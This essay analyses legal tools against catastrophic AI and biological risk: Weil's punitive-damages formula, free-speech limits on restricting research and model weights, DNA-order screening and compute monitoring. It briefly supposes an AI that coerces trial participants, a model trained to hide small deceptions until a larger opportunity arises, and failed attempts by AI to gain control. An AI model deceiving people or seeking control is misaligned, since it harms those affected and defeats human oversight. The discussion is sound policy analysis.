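He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, which is split among the hundred participants, so each receives another $20 million.

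*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives his general formula:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the amount of punitive damages that one claimant receives.
- **N** is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system.
- **CP** is the claimant's ordinary compensation.
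- **CT** is the total compensable harm to all victims.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against this claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If halving the expected injury also halves that risk, EP is 1. If it reduces the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- **EA** is the average of this measure over all the compensable injuries.

Suppose that a developer took a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss (N) is $80 billion. Consider a claimant who suffered 1% of the compensable harm. If precautions against her injury would have reduced the extinction risk by the average amount (EP = EA), she would receive $800 million. If they would have reduced it by only half as much, she would receive $400 million.

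The formula is meant to stop developers from concentrating on preventing minor accidents. If a developer halved the compensable harm without reducing the risk of extinction, N would still be $80 billion and the remaining victims would share the same total. The developer could lower its punitive damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk or by avoiding compensable accidents altogether.

The size of the award depends on how a court interprets CT, which Weil defines as expected harm but proposes to estimate from the harm the system actually did. Suppose the chance of any compensable accident was one in ten. If CT means actual harm, the victims together receive $80 billion when an accident happens, but the developer's expected cost beforehand is only $8 billion, a tenth of what it should be. If CT means the harm expected beforehand, the victims' shares add up to ten times as much, or $800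 billion. That would give the developer the right incentive if it could pay, but hardly any company could.

### Would a court award $800 million?

If the victims' losses totalled $100 million, the claimant who received $800 million would have lost $1 million, so her punitive damages would be 800 times her compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. Punitive damages of nine times her loss would give the claimant $9 million, about 1% of what she would get under Weil's formula.

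Some precedent supports larger ratios. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm if it had succeeded. A claimant could compare that scheme to an AI system that nearly caused a catastrophe. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, and nearly all of N is possible harm to such people.

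Weil accepts that courts are unlikely to adopt his proposal on their own. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he notes that Shavell and Mitchell Polinsky made a similar economic case for punitive damages years ago and courts did not follow them. He argues that requiring malice or recklessness makes little sense if the aim is to deter behaviour that ordinary compensation deters too weakly. State legislatures could remove that requirement. A statute would also warn developers in advance, which he thinks might answer the Supreme Court's concerns about fairness. The warning would help, but a state cannot override the Constitution, so the limits on ratios could still defeat the award.

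Weil also wants developers to carry insurance coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, partly to give a more cautious party, the insurer, a say in decisions. But some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages, so insurers there would have no reason to charge for them. Trout and colleagues note that limiting or barring punitive damages could make liability easier to insure, which would defeat Weil's purpose. In February 2026, Weil was still proposing strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages together, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. No legislature appears to have enacted the combination.

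### Estimating a one-in-a-million risk

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. N is $80 billion if the jury accepts one expert's estimate of one in a million, but $80 million if it accepts another's estimate of one in a billion. Both experts could be competent and honest, and the jurors would have little basis for choosing between them.

Weil suggests that researchers break the estimate into parts. For each way a system might cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that it is able to do so and the chance that it would do so if able. Multiplying a 1% chance of the ability by a 1-in-10,000 chance of using it, for example, gives one in a million. They would then multiply each result by the harm and add up the products. The total would be a minimum, because it would leave out dangers nobody had thought to test for. This method puts most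 of the uncertainty in the second probability, which is harder to measure.

He also argues that regulators, too, must decide how large the risk is, at least implicitly, and must do so before seeing how a system fails, while a jury can examine an actual failure. He adds that individual juries can be wrong without spoiling the incentive, provided their errors are not biased in one direction.

The second reply works only if the developer can pay the largest awards. Suppose that the correct award is $80 billion, that half of juries would award $8 billion and half $152 billion, and that the developer has $80 billion. The awards average $80 billion, but the developer would pay either $8 billion or everything it has, an average of $44 billion. Because it can't pay more than the correct award, the overestimates no longer offset the underestimates.

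The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more mechanical rule, under which punitive damages would rise with the number of warning signs present from a fixed list. This would give juries less discretion. Weil objects that the list is arbitrary and that many of its items are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgement. But he would welcome a simpler formula if someone could find one that followed the real risk closely enough.

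### When the small accidents disappear

A developer might train a model to stop small acts of deception without removing whatever caused them. The model might then behave well until a much larger opportunity arose. There would be no small accidents to sue over, so Weil's formula would never apply, and the developer would look safer than before. Weil worries about this failure and proposes giving most weight to injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk, which is the purpose of EP. That helps decide how much a claimant should receive, but in this scenario there would be no claimant.

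Some catastrophes may also come without any earlier accident. Weil replies that his scheme does not need many accidents, or even one, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a survivable accident first, such as a failed attempt to gain control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face supports him to some extent, because it did limited damage. But we cannot infer from one incident how often a more capable model's danger would become apparent before it did something irreversible.

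Weil offers a rough rule for how many accidents the scheme needs. If there are 1,000 survivable accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the most anyone can insure. With an insurable limit of $20 billion, 1,000 accidents would be enough for a $20 trillion catastrophe, which is worse than Covid-19 was for American health. Covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would take 4 million accidents.

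A company worth trillions of dollars could pay more than $20 billion, so it would face the full cost after fewer accidents. But the scheme works less well as the chance of extinction rises. If that chance were 1% instead of one in a million, N would be $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, and every developer would be judgment-proof again. If survivable accidents prove rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get official approval before releasing a model, much as drug companies must for a new medicine.

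## Does freedom of speech or of science protect dangerous research?

American law gives the government the most freedom to restrict experiments, such as making bird flu more transmissible, and the least to restrict publication of their results. Courts are still working out how to treat software, including the model weights that an AI company may release.

The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", which includes describing a method in a journal. Growing a virus is conduct, even if the scientist wants to write about it. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a case about travel to Cuba, the Supreme Court held that the right to publish does not include an unlimited right to gather information. Ordinary safety rules for laboratories therefore need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

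Some conduct expresses an idea. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), about a man who burned his draft card, the Supreme Court allowed restrictions on such conduct if they serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burden expression no more than necessary. A ban on an experiment because a virus might escape should easily pass this test. If the ban is instead meant to keep someone from copying the published result, it is easier to challenge, because its purpose is to stop information from spreading.

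### The hydrogen bomb article

A prior restraint legally bars speech or publication before it takes place. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely" do the country or its people "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers usually treat this as the test in national security cases, although only one other justice joined his opinion.

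Nuclear weapons have a stricter secrecy law than any other subject. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons are "restricted data" unless officials declassify them. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret as soon as someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Nobody may disclose it if they have reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a court for an injunction to prevent disclosure.

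A court has directly considered this rule only once. In February 1979, the magazine The Progressive sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who thought citizens needed the information to debate nuclear policy. The department asked the magazine to remove the secret parts, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

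In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (W.D. Wis. 1979), Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction stopping a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody could build one in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that a mistake in its favor "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Only the first mistake could be corrected later, a difference he called the "disparity of risk".

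The magazine appealed, but other publications printed the information before a higher court could rule, so the injunction did not keep it secret. The government then dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979 (*United States v. Progressive Inc*, MTSU's First Amendment Encyclopedia). Because no higher court ruled, Warren's decision does not bind other courts.

### Could a small chance of catastrophe meet the test?

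Most existential risks would fail Stewart's test if it were taken literally. If a paper has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a pandemic, nobody can claim that publishing it will "surely" cause damage. And if an attacker needed years to make the virus, the damage would not be immediate.

Warren got around this problem by counting the increased danger as a harm in itself. He found that publication would harm the country directly and immediately "by accelerating the capacity" of some nations to make hydrogen bombs, whether or not anyone ever used one. A government lawyer could similarly argue that publishing a method for enhancing bird flu immediately and permanently increases the number of people who could make the virus.

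Almost any dual-use paper increases some risk, so on this reasoning the test would exclude very little. A court would at least want to know how large the increase was. Warren had sworn statements from weapons scientists about a bomb that already existed. A lawyer arguing about bird flu could point to a real virus and to ferrets that had caught it. For mirror life or an uncontrollable AI system, the experts would be predicting the effects of something nobody has made.

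A higher court today might also reject Warren's comparison of mistakes. The comparison resembles Posner's formula for injunctions, and the Supreme Court's *Winter* decision requires proof that harm is likely even when no speech is at stake.

Punishment after publication must also satisfy the First Amendment, though it is not a prior restraint. Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans one. A virologist writing for a journal normally has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

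### From encryption code to model weights

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an export licence to publish it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel held that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to explain their ideas, as mathematicians use equations.

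The judges objected that officials could refuse a licence to publish code whenever publication seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no clearer standard. The 90-day deadline also stopped applying if officials referred a case to the President, and an applicant who was refused could not go to court. The judges did not hold that every licensing requirement for publishing code would be unlawful.

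*Bernstein* is not binding either, because the full court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case, which then became moot. The most important recent ruling is the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (February 2026), which concerned computer files for 3D-printing guns. The judges agreed that code can be speech, but held that anyone who claims this protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. They borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that nobody has a free speech right to rob a bank, even if doing so might be an excellent way to teach bank robbery.

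Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. In its August 2026 petition to the Supreme Court, the company argues that federal appeals courts now disagree about when code is speech (Defense Distributed, 2026). The Court does not appear to have agreed to hear the case.

These cases matter for AI because a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads as text. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but probably not the weights. They compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer executes. They say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, but the judges in *Bernstein* expressed no opinion on it because Snuffle did not include any. The Third Circuit's ruling gives Mark and Scher better support.

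A researcher could argue that publishing an AI model's weights for colleagues to study is a form of communication. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that programmers can communicate through object code. But it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because Congress had targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed. Lawmakers who want to restrict the release of dangerous weights could rely on the same distinction.

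### Approving models or classifying research

Mark and Scher examine two ways of controlling dangerous AI. Under approval regulation, a company would need a licence to train a model, offer customers access to it or release its weights. Under a classification scheme, officials would make certain AI research secret, much as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, but he and Mark openly discuss the legal obstacles to both schemes.

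They think approval is more likely to survive. Courts accept some licensing schemes that affect speech if the law includes four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- access to a court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

How strictly a court examines the scheme would also depend on what the safety tests cover. A test of whether a model tries to escape human control is mainly about conduct. If a court agreed, the government would only have to show that the test was substantially related to an important interest. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a biological weapon is about the content of text, so it would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws meet that standard.

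Mark and Scher find some hope in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), but the precedent is weaker than they suggest. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The ban covered only help given to, or coordinated with, particular groups, and left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. Releasing a model to everyone looks more like independent speech, such as publishing a book, than like helping a particular group.

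Classification would be a traditional prior restraint, so the government would have to meet Stewart's test. Mark and Scher pointed out in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated any such destruction. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of danger, but it did limited damage. Classification would also silence academics, who have the strongest claim to protection. Mark and Scher therefore advise against blanket research bans and would limit secrecy to findings that pose a direct and immediate danger.

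Disclosure rules raise a different free speech problem because they compel developers to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection. The developer xAI has appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Rules requiring safety reports may be easier to challenge, because a company's assessment of whether its model could cause a catastrophe is less like product information. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

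### Authority, speed and fair procedure

A scheme that respects free speech can still fail if Congress never authorised it. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Courts also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute after *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the power to license frontier models or classify AI research. The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to collect information from developers, is mainly for securing supplies, not for keeping products off the market.

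In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to use existing law. It sent Anthropic a confidential letter ordering it to deny foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unless it had an export licence, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes letters that tell a single company it needs an export licence as fairly routine for semiconductors, but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

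The order's legal basis was weak. Export rules restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The government's best reply is that a rival could copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order. Access to Fable 5 returned within weeks, and no court appears to have decided whether the order was lawful.

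Wide discretion also lets officials punish a company for its opinions. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the administration had illegally punished Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models without restrictions. She found the government's continued talks with Anthropic inconsistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*). But the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that an appeals court had upheld a parallel measure under a different statute.

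Even with clear authority, a new agency would be slow. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 60, and review of the final rule another 90. That is 240 days, not counting the time spent writing the rule. Complicated rules may need 180 days of comment. The agency must also get approval for the forms it uses to collect information from companies. Mark and Scher put that process at up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

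They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. That would help an agency keep up with new models, but public comments reveal mistakes. A court can also still strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem. A better compromise might be to let the agency issue an urgent rule at once, take comments afterwards and replace that rule within a year.

Due process requires fair treatment of anyone who might lose a licence. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might have been at fault. An AI company could demand a similar hearing. But courts let officials act before a hearing in an emergency, for example by seizing diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect courts to allow the same for a model that poses an imminent danger. They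 also recommend that the law state when a developer's legal entitlement begins, and that licences expire unless renewed.

### Freedom of science in Europe

Germany's constitution protects the experiment itself. Article 5(3) declares science and research free, and the constitutional court has long defined research broadly, as any serious and systematic attempt to find the truth. Lawmakers can restrict this freedom only to protect something else the constitution protects, such as life, health or the environment. The restriction must help achieve that purpose, be no stricter than necessary, and be proportionate overall.

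German scientists therefore start with a stronger right than Americans, but the government can limit it without proof of danger. In November 2010, the constitutional court upheld rules on genetically modified crops that restricted research, including a public register of field sites and strict liability to neighbouring farmers. It held that lawmakers could act against long-term risks that science had not yet established. The same reasoning could probably justify a German law on enhanced viruses, especially if the law permitted experiments with strong safeguards instead of banning them all.

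Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". Under Article 52, a law may limit this right if the limit is proportionate, leaves the essence of the right intact, and either serves the general interest or protects other people's rights. The EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have applied these articles to a dangerous experiment.

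Europe's main dispute over publication arose from Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper. The Dutch government had no law for reviewing such papers, so in March 2012 it told him he needed an export licence to send the details outside the EU. He at first planned to publish without one, which could have meant up to six years in prison, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He then applied under protest and got the licence in April.

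His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the licence requirement in court. EU export rules exempt basic scientific research, but Fouchier's experiment was hard to classify because finding out which mutations let a virus spread through the air is a basic question, while making such a virus is also a practical goal. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) explains that the appeals court found the lower court should never have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. After more than three years, scientists still had no binding answer on whether they needed a licence.

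The EU AI Act creates similar uncertainty for software. It has exemptions for scientific research, but *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that uploading a model to a public website alongside a paper may count as placing the model on the market, even if it is free. Researchers could then have some of the same duties as large companies.

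### Is there a moral right to research?

Supporters of a right to research argue that freedom to discuss ideas is worth little if the state can stop people from testing them. The American legal scholar John Robertson argued this in *The Scientist's Right to Research* (1978), treating experiments as a necessary step towards scientific speech. A UN treaty on economic, social and cultural rights also obliges its members to respect the "freedom indispensable for scientific research", though the United States has never ratified it.

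Freedom of research can also be defended on practical grounds, because officials are poor judges of which discoveries will matter and secrecy makes it harder for other scientists to find mistakes. If the government classified research on how AI models deceive people, it might keep the findings from engineers who could fix the problem.

The opposing argument is that a right to learn does not include a right to impose deadly risks on people who have not agreed to them. We let climbers risk their own lives, but a flu experiment could kill people with no connection to the laboratory. Warren argued in the hydrogen bomb case that people must be alive to enjoy freedom of speech. His argument would justify almost any censorship unless it required some evidence that the danger is real.

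Withholding a result can sometimes prevent a disaster. In 1940, physicists in the United States voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made a similar measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of. But the physicists could recognise a dangerous result because they understood the weapon it might lead to, and scientists and officials will often have much less idea of what someone could do with a new finding.

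The argument that freedom of speech or of science includes no right to endanger others is strongest when applied to experiments, because a safety rule can remove the danger without forbidding anyone to discuss the subject. It is weakest when a published idea becomes harmful only if someone else misuses it.

### Writing a law that can survive

A lawmaker worried about airborne bird flu should therefore regulate laboratory work first. The statute could require scientists to get a licence before making the virus more transmissible in mammals, whatever they plan to write about it. It should list preventing accidents among its purposes and cite evidence such as past laboratory infections, so that it does not look like disguised censorship.

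If lawmakers also want to control publication, the rule should cover only the technical details someone would need to make the virus, and leave scientists free to publish their conclusions and criticise the policy. It might give officials 14 days to go to court, where they would have to prove the danger, and let the scientist publish if officials missed the deadline. Even this rule might fail Stewart's test, but it would avoid the open-ended delay and discretion that the judges condemned in *Bernstein*.

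For AI, Congress should expressly give an agency power over both training and release, and define the dangerous abilities it may test for. Restrictions should depend on what a model can do, such as break into a secure network without help, rather than on the opinions in its output. The agency should publish its standards, give reasons for every refusal, and offer a hearing before it withdraws a licence or, in an emergency, promptly afterwards.

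Lawmakers should also put any limits on publication in a separate part of the statute, with a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes that part down. Otherwise, a successful challenge to a rule about journal articles could end laboratory licensing.

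## Can the rules be enforced against hidden work and work abroad?

Even a licensing law that courts uphold can fail to reach a laboratory that officials do not know about, or one in a country with no such law. Officials can find some hidden research by monitoring the supplies it needs, such as synthetic DNA or thousands of advanced chips, and insiders may report some of the rest. Research abroad is harder to control because a government can withhold its own money but normally cannot inspect a foreign laboratory without the host country's consent.

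### Inputs that officials can watch

An input is worth watching if the research requires it and few suppliers sell it. Advanced AI chips fit well. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the best ones. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips uses as much electricity as a town, so it shows up in power companies' records and satellite images. Synthetic DNA fits less well. Building a virus from a computer file requires it, but many companies sell it and some laboratories print their own.

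High-containment laboratories are easy to count because they need special ventilation and waste treatment, which are hard to hide. The Global BioLabs project, run by academics in Britain and the United States, counted 51 laboratories of the highest safety level operating in 2023. But a list of them mainly shows where careful scientists work. Nothing physically stops a reckless scientist from enhancing a virus in an ordinary building, and the Reedley laboratory was in a warehouse.

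Some research leaves almost no trace. An engineer with a whiteboard and a few chips might find a way to train AI models with far less computation, and a biologist can design a new protein on a rented computer. To detect such work, officials would have to read private files or question researchers about their ideas, which is far more intrusive than inspecting a building.

### Screening DNA orders

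In 2006, journalists at *The Guardian* bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with the genes of known pathogens and toxins and check who is buying. If a sequence looks dangerous, staff ask whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most big suppliers were screening voluntarily by 2024, but smaller ones were inconsistent.

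Britain encourages synthetic nucleic acid screening through voluntary guidance, the United States makes it a condition of public funding, and the EU may soon require it of every supplier. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three approaches.

The White House issued the current American policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to use certified suppliers for synthetic DNA and RNA and for the benchtop machines that print them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* lists the requirements for certification. A supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology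 (NIST) has verified, check its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software has not cleared, with limited exceptions for offline use. The penalties are the same as in the July policy on high-risk research and include the loss of federal funding for up to five years.

Like other funding conditions, NSTM-6 does not cover work done without federal money. About 25% of American research on human pathogens falls into this group, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, and a supplier that serves only private customers need not screen at all. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who worried about orders too short to need screening, and Gigi Gronvall, who worried about the many benchtop machines already in use.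 Manufacturers are encouraged but not obliged to take these machines back. NIST has to do much of the work quickly, and it is unclear whether it will get the money.

Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap for private customers. The industry wants regulation, partly because firms that screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter in which leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI ask for a screening law. Neither bill appears to have passed by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

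The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, covers everyone who sells or uses synthetic DNA in the country. Under the guidance, suppliers should verify the customer's identity for every order and request updated information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Suppliers are not legally required to follow it. In August 2026, Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* reported that the government was considering compulsory screening. The government does not appear to have introduced a bill since.

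The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025. It would require screening by every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, whoever the customer is. National authorities would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue. Suppliers in the EU have no such duty yet, and Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the Act in 2027.

China has no national rules for screening synthetic DNA orders, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have promised to screen them. American buyers purchase 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a commercial reason to meet American standards. Mehta and Hopkins think that rules for the whole American market could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. NSTM-6 will probably have a smaller effect because it binds only buyers with federal money.

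In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to suppliers that screen, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker who tried three at random would have about a 63% chance of getting the order past at least one (1 − 0.72³), but a 98% chance of having the order caught by at least one (1 − 0.28³). Suppliers therefore need to report suspicious orders to the police, because an attacker who is only refused can try elsewhere.

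Monrad and colleagues also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might let an order through. This is hard to combine with certification, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified.

### Counting chips

Large AI training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. An Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁴ operations, about a fortieth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1, would take one chip about 80 years, 16 chips about five years, and 1,000 chips about a month.

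Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are being used for. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training, and they would repeat short parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots. Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips. If 2% of a data centre's chips were working on a hidden project, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

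No country appears to run such a system, and the EU and state AI laws rely mainly on developers to report how much computation they use. Chips are also smuggled. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that one network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under a week.

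Better training methods are a more lasting problem. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take one sixty-fourth as many. Sixteen chips could then train it in about four weeks instead of five years, and a register of large data centres would not detect the work.

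### Inspectors and insiders

Inspection is easier when inspectors know where to go and the host government lets them in, as with the two laboratories that keep smallpox virus. Most biology laboratories are harder to inspect because scientists could use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can empty a freezer before a scheduled visit. To leave less time for hiding evidence, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member appears ever to have done so. A wrong accusation would be embarrassing, and the accused country might demand an inspection in return.

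Insiders have sometimes revealed secret work that inspectors could not. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that bans such weapons. Western governments learned how large the programme was from scientists who had worked in it, including Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992.

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing someone for reporting a danger, and may override secrecy agreements. California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer without those duties who discovered a danger would have to rely on general employment law. A federal bill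 introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people, but it does not appear to have passed. A scientist whose own government runs a hidden programme would get no help from any of these laws and would probably need asylum in another country.

Officials also want to hear about near misses, such as a torn glove that did not lead to an infection, because they reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt. But fear of punishment can stop people from reporting them. In NASA's confidential reporting scheme for American pilots, analysts remove names from the reports before sharing them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within 10 days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

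Denmark's experience shows how strongly the threat of punishment can discourage reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to file about 15 incident reports a year. In 2001, a new law made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them, and Naviair, the state company that runs air traffic control, received 980 in the first year. The increase is too large to be explained by more incidents, so controllers must have left most incidents unreported before. Managers could now see problems they had known nothing about, though the figures do not show that flying became safer.

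Legislators could offer laboratories and AI companies a similar deal, with protection for honest mistakes that staff report promptly and severe penalties for concealment. They would also have to decide whether victims' lawyers could use the reports. Allowing this would discourage candid reporting, but forbidding it would make negligence even harder to prove.

### Federal money in foreign laboratories

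The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research bars federal support for any life sciences research in a "country of concern". The executive order behind the policy gave China as an example. The policy also bars support for work in other foreign countries by an institution or individual of concern. The ban applies even to safe research, so it would cover a study of rice genes in Wuhan as well as one of bat viruses.

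For research abroad, the funding agency must assess the risk and make sure the laboratory meets American safety standards. Applicants must name their foreign collaborators and tell the agency if they change. Officials had until 17 November to draw up a list of entities of concern and publish it "as appropriate", but no public list appears to exist yet.

The EcoHealth Alliance case shows why officials wanted stricter rules. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It had to tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. NIH concluded that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment that crossed this limit, and had filed an annual report nearly two years late. EcoHealth disputed both the science and the blame for the delay. The institute never supplied the laboratory notebooks that NIH requested.

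The Department of Health and Human Services barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023. Its later five-year ban on EcoHealth also covered the organisation's former president, Peter Daszak. These penalties are a serious warning to American organisations that pass money abroad, but the department did not get the notebooks as a result. A complete ban on funding also weakens oversight, because a government that funds no work in a country has no contract there entitling it to ask for records.

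### Do strict rules drive research away?

People who oppose strict rules often predict that scientists will leave the country. Wilson, in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, gives the example of Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human being in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned human cloning. His threat is weak evidence that scientists would leave, and he never produced a clone in either country.

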